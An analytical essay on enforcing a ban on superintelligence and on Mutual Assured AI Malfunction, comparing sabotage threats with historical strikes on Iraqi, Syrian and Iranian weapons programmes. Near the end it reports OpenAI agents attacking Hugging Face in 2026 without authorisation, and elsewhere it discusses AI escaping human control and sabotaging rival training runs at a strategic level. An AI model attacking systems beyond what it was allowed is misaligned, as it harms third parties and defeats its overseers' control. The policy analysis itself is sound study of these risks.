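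| Refusal to sell chips and chipmaking equipment | Technical body, by default | The buyer is outside the agreement |
| Sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans | Each member; the council can call for sanctions | A violation, or credible evidence of work on superintelligence |
| Sabotage, seizure or destruction of chips | Any member | Credible evidence, and normally only after other measures |

Under these rules, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre, but any member could attack that data centre without a vote, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* removes the veto on inspections. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves inspections by majority.

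Under the draft, a member that attacks must publicly explain which AI assets it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these terms because they think a clear threat would better deter even leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them.

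The draft does not define "credible evidence". In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq because of weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years earlier. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with AI, since training and inference look much alike from outside a data centre. Members could reduce the danger by requiring stronger evidence for harsher measures. For example, a refused inspection might justify an embargo, while an attack would require evidence from several independent sources.

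### Denial and punishment

Denial takes away something the project needs, such as chips, and can work even if the government never changes its mind. Punishment, such as a ban on buying the country's oil, leaves the project able to continue but gives the government a reason to abandon it.

Denial works best before a state has what it needs. Suppose superintelligence required a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. A state with ten million H100s could finish the run in about five months at 40% utilisation. If an embargo left it with only 100,000, the run would take about 40 years.

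The state could finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before it starts training. If they cut the compute needed to a third each year, its fastest option would be to wait almost three and a half years and then train for 11 months. If they cut it to a tenth each year, the state could finish in less than two and a half years, including the wait. An embargo therefore delays the state much less if research on algorithms continues. It also does little against a state that can make its own chips.

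Punishment works best when a government values what it would lose more than it values the project. The government must also believe that complying will end the punishment, or it gains nothing by giving in. Superintelligence is a difficult case because a government that expects it to bring world dominance may also expect that dominance to end the sanctions. Sanctions also tend to take years to hurt, while a training run may take months.

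### The record against weapons programmes

The table summarises seven attempts to stop or slow a weapons programme. Estimates of the delay are uncertain, because nobody knows how fast each programme would have moved without interference.

| Case | Aim | Means | Estimated delay | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Destroy the Osirak reactor | Israeli air strike | Disputed | A larger, secret programme |
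| Iraq, 1991–98 | Remove all weapons of mass destruction | Inspections, sanctions and air strikes | Nuclear programme never resumed | Invasion in 2003 |
| Syria, 2007 | Destroy a suspected reactor | Israeli air strike | No known attempt to rebuild | No retaliation |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Slow uranium enrichment | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines |
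| North Korea, since 2006 | Reverse its nuclear programme | UN sanctions | No clear delay | Five more tests and dozens of warheads |
| Iran, June 2025 | Destroy enrichment plants | Israeli and American air strikes | About six months | Inspectors shut out of the bombed sites |
| Iran, 2026 | Prevent a bomb, among other aims | War and a naval blockade | None in the first two months | Stalled talks and disrupted oil supplies |

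### Did the Osirak strike backfire?

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to argue that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the Tuwaitha nuclear site. By 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the work, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the "preventive war paradox", in which a successful attack makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

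Defenders of the strike note that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli commander behind the raid for making that war easier. Braut-Hegghammer's own findings partly support this view, because losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower, harder technical route. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and inspectors were monitoring it. So the strike may have closed a route that Iraq was unlikely to complete and given Saddam Hussein a stronger reason to try another.

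Braut-Hegghammer offers a more general hypothesis in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state with little nuclear technology may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that is partway to making its own nuclear fuel might either give up or try harder, and one that has mastered the whole process may speed up its program. Syria, which appears to have relied on North Korean help, fits the first group. It never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to respond.

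A strike remains risky even if it is not publicly acknowledged. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli security institute INSS, warns that the attacker could face international sanctions and retaliation that grows into full-scale war. It also notes that waiting can allow a better solution, as happened when Libya gave up its nuclear programme.

### Inspections and sanctions without a strike

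Iraq after 1991 is the most successful case of disarmament in the table, but the conditions were unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council made it accept intrusive inspections under severe sanctions, which caused great hardship among civilians. Inspectors destroyed what remained of the nuclear programme. After disputes over access, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and inspectors stayed away for almost four years. With no inspectors there to confirm that Iraq had disarmed, it became much easier to believe that it had not.

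North Korea shows that a determined government can withstand sanctions. The Security Council imposed them after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, but China remained its main trading partner and kept its economy going. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions were not enough. The Agreed Framework of 1994 had worked better for a time. North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, though it also secretly worked on enriching uranium.

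### Iran, from sabotage to war

The Stuxnet worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant break down. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the total, and soon expanded the plant. The worm also spread to computers in other countries. The sabotage avoided an open war, but it delayed the programme only once, and Iran learned what to defend against.

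In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and after the strikes they raised this to nine months to a year (Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*, 2026). An early assessment had put the delay at "maybe a few months", but President Trump insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme (Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

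The physical damage was extensive and in many places catastrophic, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. The damage could still have caused only a short delay, because Iran apparently kept its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

A much larger war began on 28 February 2026. Two months later, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon had not changed. Most American attacks had targeted conventional forces and leaders, and the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists. The former inspector David Albright told Reuters that although knowledge can't be bombed, know-how "certainly can be destroyed", so the killings may have delayed Iran in ways the estimate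 does not capture.

The war has also badly hurt the countries that started it. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil supplies. By late August, the war was draining American military stocks and political support (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026). In November, the talks were stalled and the United States was blockading Iranian ports (ABC News, *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations*, 2026).

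The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more at much lower cost. Iran accepted limits after years of sanctions, and the Security Council lifted most of its sanctions in return. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could also check the uranium. Sanctions had worked as part of this bargain, but it failed after the United States left in 2018 and Iran gradually exceeded the limits.

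### From centrifuges to data centres

If a state imports all its chips, bombing its data centre could delay it for longer than bombing a centrifuge plant delayed Iran, because an embargo would stop it from replacing the chips. Its position would be more like Syria's. China could rebuild, because it makes some of its own chips and has many skilled researchers. Force would therefore work best against the states that an embargo already hurts most.

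A model's weights would be even easier to protect from an attack than Iran's uranium, because they fit on a few hard drives and developers regularly save copies during training. If a state had other chips, it could continue an interrupted run from the last copy. After a first attack, it would probably spread its remaining chips over smaller sites, which are harder to find.

Attacks can also destroy the cooperation that inspectors depend on. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

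Iran now says inspectors may not enter the damaged sites until the war permanently ends. Stephen N R reported in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that an Iranian minister had suggested requests for access might really be attempts to find out how well American weapons had worked. There is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb, but nobody outside Iran can rule it out.

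Iraq's Osirak reactor was under inspection when Israel bombed it, and many of the other programmes studied in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also under inspection. An AI treaty would create the same fear of attack. A government might see the treaty's register of chip clusters as a list of targets and omit its most important site.

### Force against a threat that is not imminent

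The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force to maintain peace. Many lawyers think a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite a standard from the 1840s, under which the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer accept a right to attack a danger that might arise later. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

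Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence under Article 51 may require pre-emptive action, because a superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly. This goes well beyond the usual reading of the article. A training run is not an armed attack, and the government behind it may have no hostile intent. Their argument is strongest if nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, because the last chance to act would come before any attack. But the American government used similar reasoning about weapons of mass destruction in 2002, shortly before it invaded Iraq.

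A treaty could partly change the law for its members by having them consent in advance to measures on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. MIRI's draft goes further. It would let a single member act alone, and it would also apply to states that had left the treaty or never joined. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

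The UN Security Council can treat a danger as a threat to peace before an attack is imminent, and its decisions bind all member states. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could forbid the development of superintelligence everywhere and authorise sanctions or force against violators, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

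Most states can legally refuse to sell chips without such a resolution, unless they have promised otherwise in a trade agreement. The legality of sabotage is more doubtful. Legal experts convened by a NATO-backed research centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

### When the violator is a nuclear power with a veto

If the United States or China openly resumed training after joining a ban, it could veto any Security Council resolution and block a finding by MIRI's council. An attack on its data centres might start a nuclear war. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did, and none of the three targeted attacks on nuclear sites that the Belfer Center lists was against a state that already had nuclear weapons. Critics can therefore argue that a ban would be enforceable only against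 weaker countries. Those countries would have little reason to accept a ban that the strongest could ignore.

Supporters can reply that a great power would have its own reasons to comply, as in the assurance game, if its leaders feared losing control of a superintelligence. This reply fails if the leaders think the danger is small.

The threat that a rival would also leave the ban could deter even leaders who see little danger in superintelligence. In the payoff table for two rivals, a side with such leaders expects 7.8 if it races alone but −5 if its rival races too. If the rival would resume development as soon as it discovered the violation, breaking the ban would benefit the violator only if it had more than a 39% chance of winning before the rival could respond. The rival would therefore need to detect the violation early and keep its own chips and researchers ready.

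Trade also gives other countries some leverage. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory for its AI chips, though these countries depend on the United States for their security. China used its own leverage in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports. Within weeks, the two countries agreed to suspend the controls and lower some American tariffs. But AI companies have large stocks of chips, so a trade war might hurt the whole economy long before it stopped a training run.

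Scher and colleagues suggest arrangements that the two countries could make in advance. Each could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chip clusters, or they could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if either side left the agreement. Either arrangement would work faster than sanctions and be less dangerous than bombing. But a government planning to cheat could look for ways to defeat the switches, and an honest one might fear that its rival would use them during an unrelated crisis.

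The threat to resume development is also least credible from the governments that most want the ban. A government with the beliefs in the third row of the payoff table would rather hold back alone than join a race, so it would not carry out a threat to race, and its rival might know this. The government would have to rely on trade or threaten to sabotage its rival's project.

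## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that cannot get a rival to accept a ban can still try to convince the rival that building superintelligence would not be worthwhile. A threat can deter by denial, if the rival expects its project to fail, or by punishment, if the rival expects the harm it would suffer for succeeding to outweigh the benefits.

Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. Neither the United States nor Russia could stop a large missile attack, but each could destroy the attacker afterwards. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial, because rivals would sabotage a project before it produced a dangerous AI system.

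Either kind of threat has four requirements. The builder has to know which step would trigger a response, and the rival has to be able to see that step. The rival also needs the means to respond, and the builder has to believe that the rival would use them. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet, because carrying out a threat can also hurt the side that made it. A Chinese warning about a data centre in Texas would do little to deter Americans who think that Chinese leaders fear a war more than the data centre.

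### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may develop weapons that overcome every defence, including nuclear deterrence. If it loses control, the system may threaten everyone. The watching state is in danger either way, so it has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A government that expects rivals to intervene should therefore not attempt to build superintelligence.

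Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

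They treat physical attacks as a last resort. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Sam Altman has speculated about doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace.

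Several measures are meant to keep the threats from causing an accidental war. Governments would tell each other in advance what would provoke each response. They would avoid fortifying data centres and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps by AI, would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

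### A forecast and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues make a forecast and a recommendation, which need different evidence. They forecast that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not those states adopt a doctrine, which is why they call MAIM the default. They recommend accepting this situation and making it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the two. They mainly disputed the forecast.

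A defender of the paper, commenting below their article, agreed that it "could have been clearer". On this reading, the paper forecasts that states can already watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and would want to if one country pulled far ahead. It advises preserving that vulnerability even when technology makes projects easier to hide.

The advice doesn't necessarily follow from the forecast. Agreed rules could prevent misunderstandings if governments would sabotage each other anyway, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine of sabotage would create a new danger. The doctrine would also require the leading country to leave some of its most valuable property open to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could instead fortify its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM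 without agreed limits.

As its defender's comment makes clear, MAIM relies on one country's lead over another to provoke sabotage, so two rivals that stay level have less reason to attack each other. Both could then reach superintelligence, unless they feared losing control of it. MAIM is therefore better suited to preventing domination by one country than to preventing superintelligence altogether.

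### When a threat would work

A small model shows how narrow the conditions for deterrence could be. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose success is worth V to the builder, and it loses K if sabotage wrecks the project. If the chance of that is q, the builder can expect (1 − q)V − qK, so it will give up if

q > V / (V + K).

If a builder would gain 10 by succeeding and lose 5 if sabotaged, deterring it requires q, the probability that a rival attacks and the attack works, to exceed 67%. A builder that sees an 80% chance of an attack, and an 80% chance that an attack would work, faces a q of only 64% and keeps building.

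Let r be the probability the rival assigns to the project bringing dominance, S the loss the rival would suffer if that happened, and E the harm to it from the escalation that an attack could cause. If an attack were sure to work, the rival would carry out its threat only if r exceeded E/S, which is 40% when E is 4 and S is 10. If an attack has only a probability s of working, r has to exceed E/(s × S), which is 50% for the same E and S when s is 80%.

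As a project advances, the rival's beliefs and the project's vulnerability both change. The table is based on the assumption that the rival becomes more worried, while the builder gains time to copy its work, spread it over more sites and defend it.

| Stage of the project | Rival's belief in danger (r) | Chance an attack works (s) | Belief needed to attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering chips | 10% | 90% | 44% | No credible threat |
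| First large training run | 30% | 85% | 47% | No credible threat |
| AI does much of the research | 60% | 75% | 53% | Builder gives up |
| AI does all of the research | 80% | 55% | 73% | Builder continues and rival attacks |
| Superintelligence is close | 95% | 30% | Over 100% | Too late to attack |

The threat works only in the third row. In the fourth, the rival is frightened enough to attack, but the builder thinks its chances are good and continues, which leads to conflict. A builder that looks ahead might abandon the project at the start because it expects to reach the third row. It might instead try to hide that stage or get through it quickly.

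The result also depends heavily on K. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as one whose programme is sabotaged. If a failed attempt leaves the builder no worse off than halting, K is zero, and the builder will try unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a builder that defies the threat has to spend heavily on protection and faces worse attacks if it persists. That makes K larger, but a prize of world dominance makes V larger too. With V at 100 and K still at 5, sabotage would need a 95% chance of success to deter the builder.

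### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers needed much less hardware than their American competitors. Research is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can recognise it.

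Spying is probably easier for China, since American laboratories have lax security and work in an open society. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but are harder to infiltrate. Either government could spread false information to look less advanced than it is. Spying would cause suspicion too, because an agent who finds out how close a rival is to superintelligence can also steal the methods for building it.

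False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. The United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and attack a harmless project, or miss a new kind of AI model and do nothing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that spies would raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. After one alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 32%, which is below the 40% threshold in the model. After a second, independent alarm, it rises to 81%, but by then it may be too late to attack.

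Arnold fears that this pressure could produce a spiral. Each side knows that the other may attack if it thinks superintelligence is near, so each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They expect MAIM's inspections and regular talks to reduce the uncertainty. Rivals would be suspicious of each other in any race, but a government that has already prepared an attack and promised to carry it out may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

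### How clear the line has to be

Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development to slicing a salami. No single improvement looks serious enough to start a war over, but together they may lead to superintelligence. CNAS (2026) describes a similar problem in its account of how American and Chinese choices would change as AGI approached. It distinguishes the phase when one country is close to AGI from the phase when that country has it, but warns that the two could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually and unseen.

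Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could use a recursion as the line for sabotage. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. They report an objection from David Abecassis of MIRI, who thinks a recursion could be over within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that better monitoring would let states draw an earlier line if necessary.

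They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Courts also enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably".

The power grid is an easier case, though, because a government knows when its own cities have lost power. The automation of research happens gradually inside another country's laboratories, and a company could keep a few people approving experiments and deny that its research was fully automated. This ambiguity may make a cautious government stop early, but a bolder one will treat it as permission to continue.

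### Spreading out, digging in and starting again

Sabotage may fail even if the rival sees the danger in time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a RAND objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could train models across several sites or put data centres underground.

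Cyberattacks might still work, but a state could learn to defend against those as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence, warns that MAIM would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. In the illustration, relying on missile strikes would raise E, the harm from escalation. If E rose from 4 to 9, the rival would need to be 90% sure of the danger before attacking, even if the attack were certain to succeed.

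Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a frontier data centre is hard to put underground because it is so large and produces so much heat. Dispersing and protecting data centres also takes time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. If a state fortified its projects anyway and refused all talks, its rivals would have a clearer sign of its intentions. The person who defended the paper in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that states could even threaten to attack a large underground data centre while it was being built.

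That would have the advantage of moving the line to a stage that satellites can see. But it would also forbid a government from protecting expensive civilian property against terrorists, spies and accidents. Few governments would accept such a rule from a rival unless the rival accepted it too.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a project, as the attacks on Iran's enrichment plants did. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but think delay is useful, because MAIM has to hold for only some years while states prepare something more stable. Targeted sabotage could also push a developer away from the riskiest methods. But delaying a project for years might take many attacks. If each successful attack delayed it by six months, a five-year delay would take ten successes in a row. If each attack had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 11%.

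### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work and find that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI project or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual |
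| Visibility | Radar and satellites see missiles coming | Projects may be secret and their abilities uncertain |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI-driven attacks may be hard to trace |
| Ability to retaliate after being hit | Very likely | Unknown |
| Success of retaliation | Very likely | Unproven, and the builder may recover |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing by themselves | AI may escape control |
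| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

Two of these conditions count against MAIM less than the table suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM stops a project in advance, so it does not need retaliation. It does not need attribution either, since a builder may give up if it expects sabotage, whoever carries it out. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

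However, this reply implies a more basic difference between MAIM and MAD. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War did not turn into open war between the superpowers because neither side could gain from striking first, and both could safely wait. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first and may lose everything by waiting. In their earlier essay, he and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

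A formal model makes a related point. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works out how large a prize would have to be before a nuclear first strike was worthwhile. If the strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy, a failure costs D and acting costs I, the prize must be at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With π at 0.5 and I at 1, the prize must be 102 if D is 100, and 1,002 if D is 1,000. Peace is therefore more secure when a nuclear war would be more destructive. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, how bad a disaster would be doesn't affect the decision to deploy, because a state can't make a disaster less likely by waiting. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute concludes that states would treat the risk of extinction as a "cost of doing business".

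That conclusion holds only if a state that waits cannot stop its rival, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage as a way for the waiting state to do so. The model is therefore a good argument that fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to stop a race, but a weaker argument against MAIM.

### Could sabotage start a war?

A country can also deter the attacks that MAIM depends on. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, so sabotage might come when the two countries were already close to fighting.

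Public opinion would probably favour the builder at present, because most people see training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger.

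They also argue that rational states that could not cooperate would attack each other's projects even without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it had no hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. A ladder of smaller responses would at least give it other choices.

This is a reasonable argument for having an escalation ladder, but states do not always stay on the lower rungs. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the conflict with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, became a much larger war.

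### What exercises and intelligence reports suggest

Whether states would behave this way depends on what their leaders believe. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which RAND tested this. Participants advised an American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

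Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, including measures that could make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them first had to judge whether the technical claims were true and how much time they had. The results fit the illustration, in which a state attacks only if r is high, and suggest that r could vary greatly between advisers who had read the same reports.

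Military action is more common in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that fall behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the game's developers have become more concerned about this over time. These games partly support the forecast that rivals would act against the leader. They provide less support for deterrence, because the leader in such a game keeps developing AI until someone attacks. The games are also limited as evidence because players do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start.

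Evidence about Chinese thinking is thin and mostly second-hand. Mazarr writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, a Chinese threat to attack American data centres would be hard to believe at present, and China might not take an American threat seriously either. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, but this is an inference rather than a report of what Chinese officials think.

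China's government might also misread what American companies are doing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. A private company could therefore provoke sabotage even if the White House had no plans for its technology.

### Reassurance and resilience

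Patell and Guest look for ways to make sabotage unnecessary. They argue that a rival would risk a preventive war only if it believed that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain that advantage, and that Washington would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival thought each of these was 50% likely, assuming the previous ones were true, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. For the combined chance to reach the illustration's threshold of 40%, each would have to be about 74% likely.

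The United States could lower the third figure by promising restraint, for example with public commitments or AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. But a future government might break the promise, and superintelligence could make any penalty for breaking it trivial. Patell and Guest therefore think that complete reassurance would be very hard to achieve, though partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

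Reassuring rivals undermines MAIM. If they become less afraid of an American superintelligence, they have less reason to attack, and the threat of sabotage no longer deters anyone from building it. Reassurance makes sense to someone who mainly fears a war between the great powers, but it also removes one of the few obstacles to building superintelligence, which is a problem for anyone who fears losing control of it.

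Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine this with better intelligence, continued investment and a broad effort to make society more resilient. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly or in every field at once, so he does not expect a single moment when one country could dominate the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for the United States to be able to withstand whatever AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

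These plans conflict with MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its AI facilities to discourage attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to leave theirs exposed. Protection is the safer choice if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, but if a recursion could produce a sudden leap, protection would shield an extremely dangerous project from anyone who wanted to stop it.

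### AI hackers and AI researchers

AI has changed both the means of sabotage and its target since Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper. Until recently, cyberattacks had a disappointing record as strategic weapons. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that three characteristics have limited most known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own could make covert sabotage cheaper and more likely to work. A state that could sabotage a project quietly would also risk less escalation, and both changes would make the threat more credible.

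The builder can use the same AI hacking abilities to find and fix its own weaknesses. It will probably have the best models, and its advantage will be greatest when its rival most needs to break in. AI hacking could therefore strengthen deterrence while the two sides are close but weaken it once one pulls ahead. MAIM was designed for the second situation.

AI agents could also launch attacks that no government ordered. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted without authorisation. If agents from an American laboratory did the same to a Chinese developer, Beijing could easily mistake the attack for state sabotage and respond in kind. MAIM may not need attribution to deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but states do need to know who attacked them to avoid a war with the wrong country. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026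 could help if officials used it quickly and believed what they heard.

Automating research brings AI developers closer to the full recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter. OpenAI's agents already produce more research output than its human staff, but this is not full recursion because people still direct the work. An outsider would struggle to tell when the last significant human role disappeared. A laboratory that relied on AI would also employ fewer people who could spy for a rival or leak a warning.

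Faster research also leaves less time for sabotage, just as it leaves inspectors less time under a ban. If a project took four months instead of a year to go from the third row of the table to the last, a government that needed three months to confirm the danger and two to prepare an attack would act too late.

So far, the United States and China have responded to these advances with a dialogue, and the United States has also tightened controls on chips. This is weak evidence against the forecast that states will turn to sabotage, because officials may not yet believe that superintelligence is near, and successful covert sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure.

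### Deterrence compared with a verified ban

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI analysis, treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default if governments agree on nothing better. It concludes that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

| | Deterrence by sabotage | Verified ban |
|---|---|---|
| What a state relies on | Its own spies and weapons | Inspectors, and its rival's cooperation |
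| What it must reveal | Nothing, unless it agrees to | Its chips and some of its work |
| Who draws the line | Each rival for itself | The parties together |
| Likely mistakes | Attacking a harmless project or missing a real one | Accusing an honest member or missing a secret run |
| If it fails | Sabotage, war or one country's dominance | A secret or open race, possibly followed by sabotage |

Deterrence requires much less trust at the start than a ban does. A government can begin immediately, without a treaty, legislative approval or its rival's consent. But it still has to trust its rival to interpret warnings correctly, to distinguish a limited attack from the start of a war, and not to attack on bad evidence. A ban requires governments to reveal more, but gives them time to discuss a suspicion before anyone acts on it.

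A false alarm under MAIM might lead to an unnecessary attack on a nuclear power, whereas under a ban with inspections it might lead to an unnecessary search. But a secret project could go undetected for longer under a ban that both sides trusted too much than under constant mutual suspicion.

A compute threshold, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would give deterrence a much clearer line than "recursion". The threat of sabotage would provide a way to enforce the treaty against a great power that could veto any formal penalty. The treaty already permits sabotage as a last resort, so supporters of the treaty and of deterrence disagree mainly about whether states should agree on a rule before using it.

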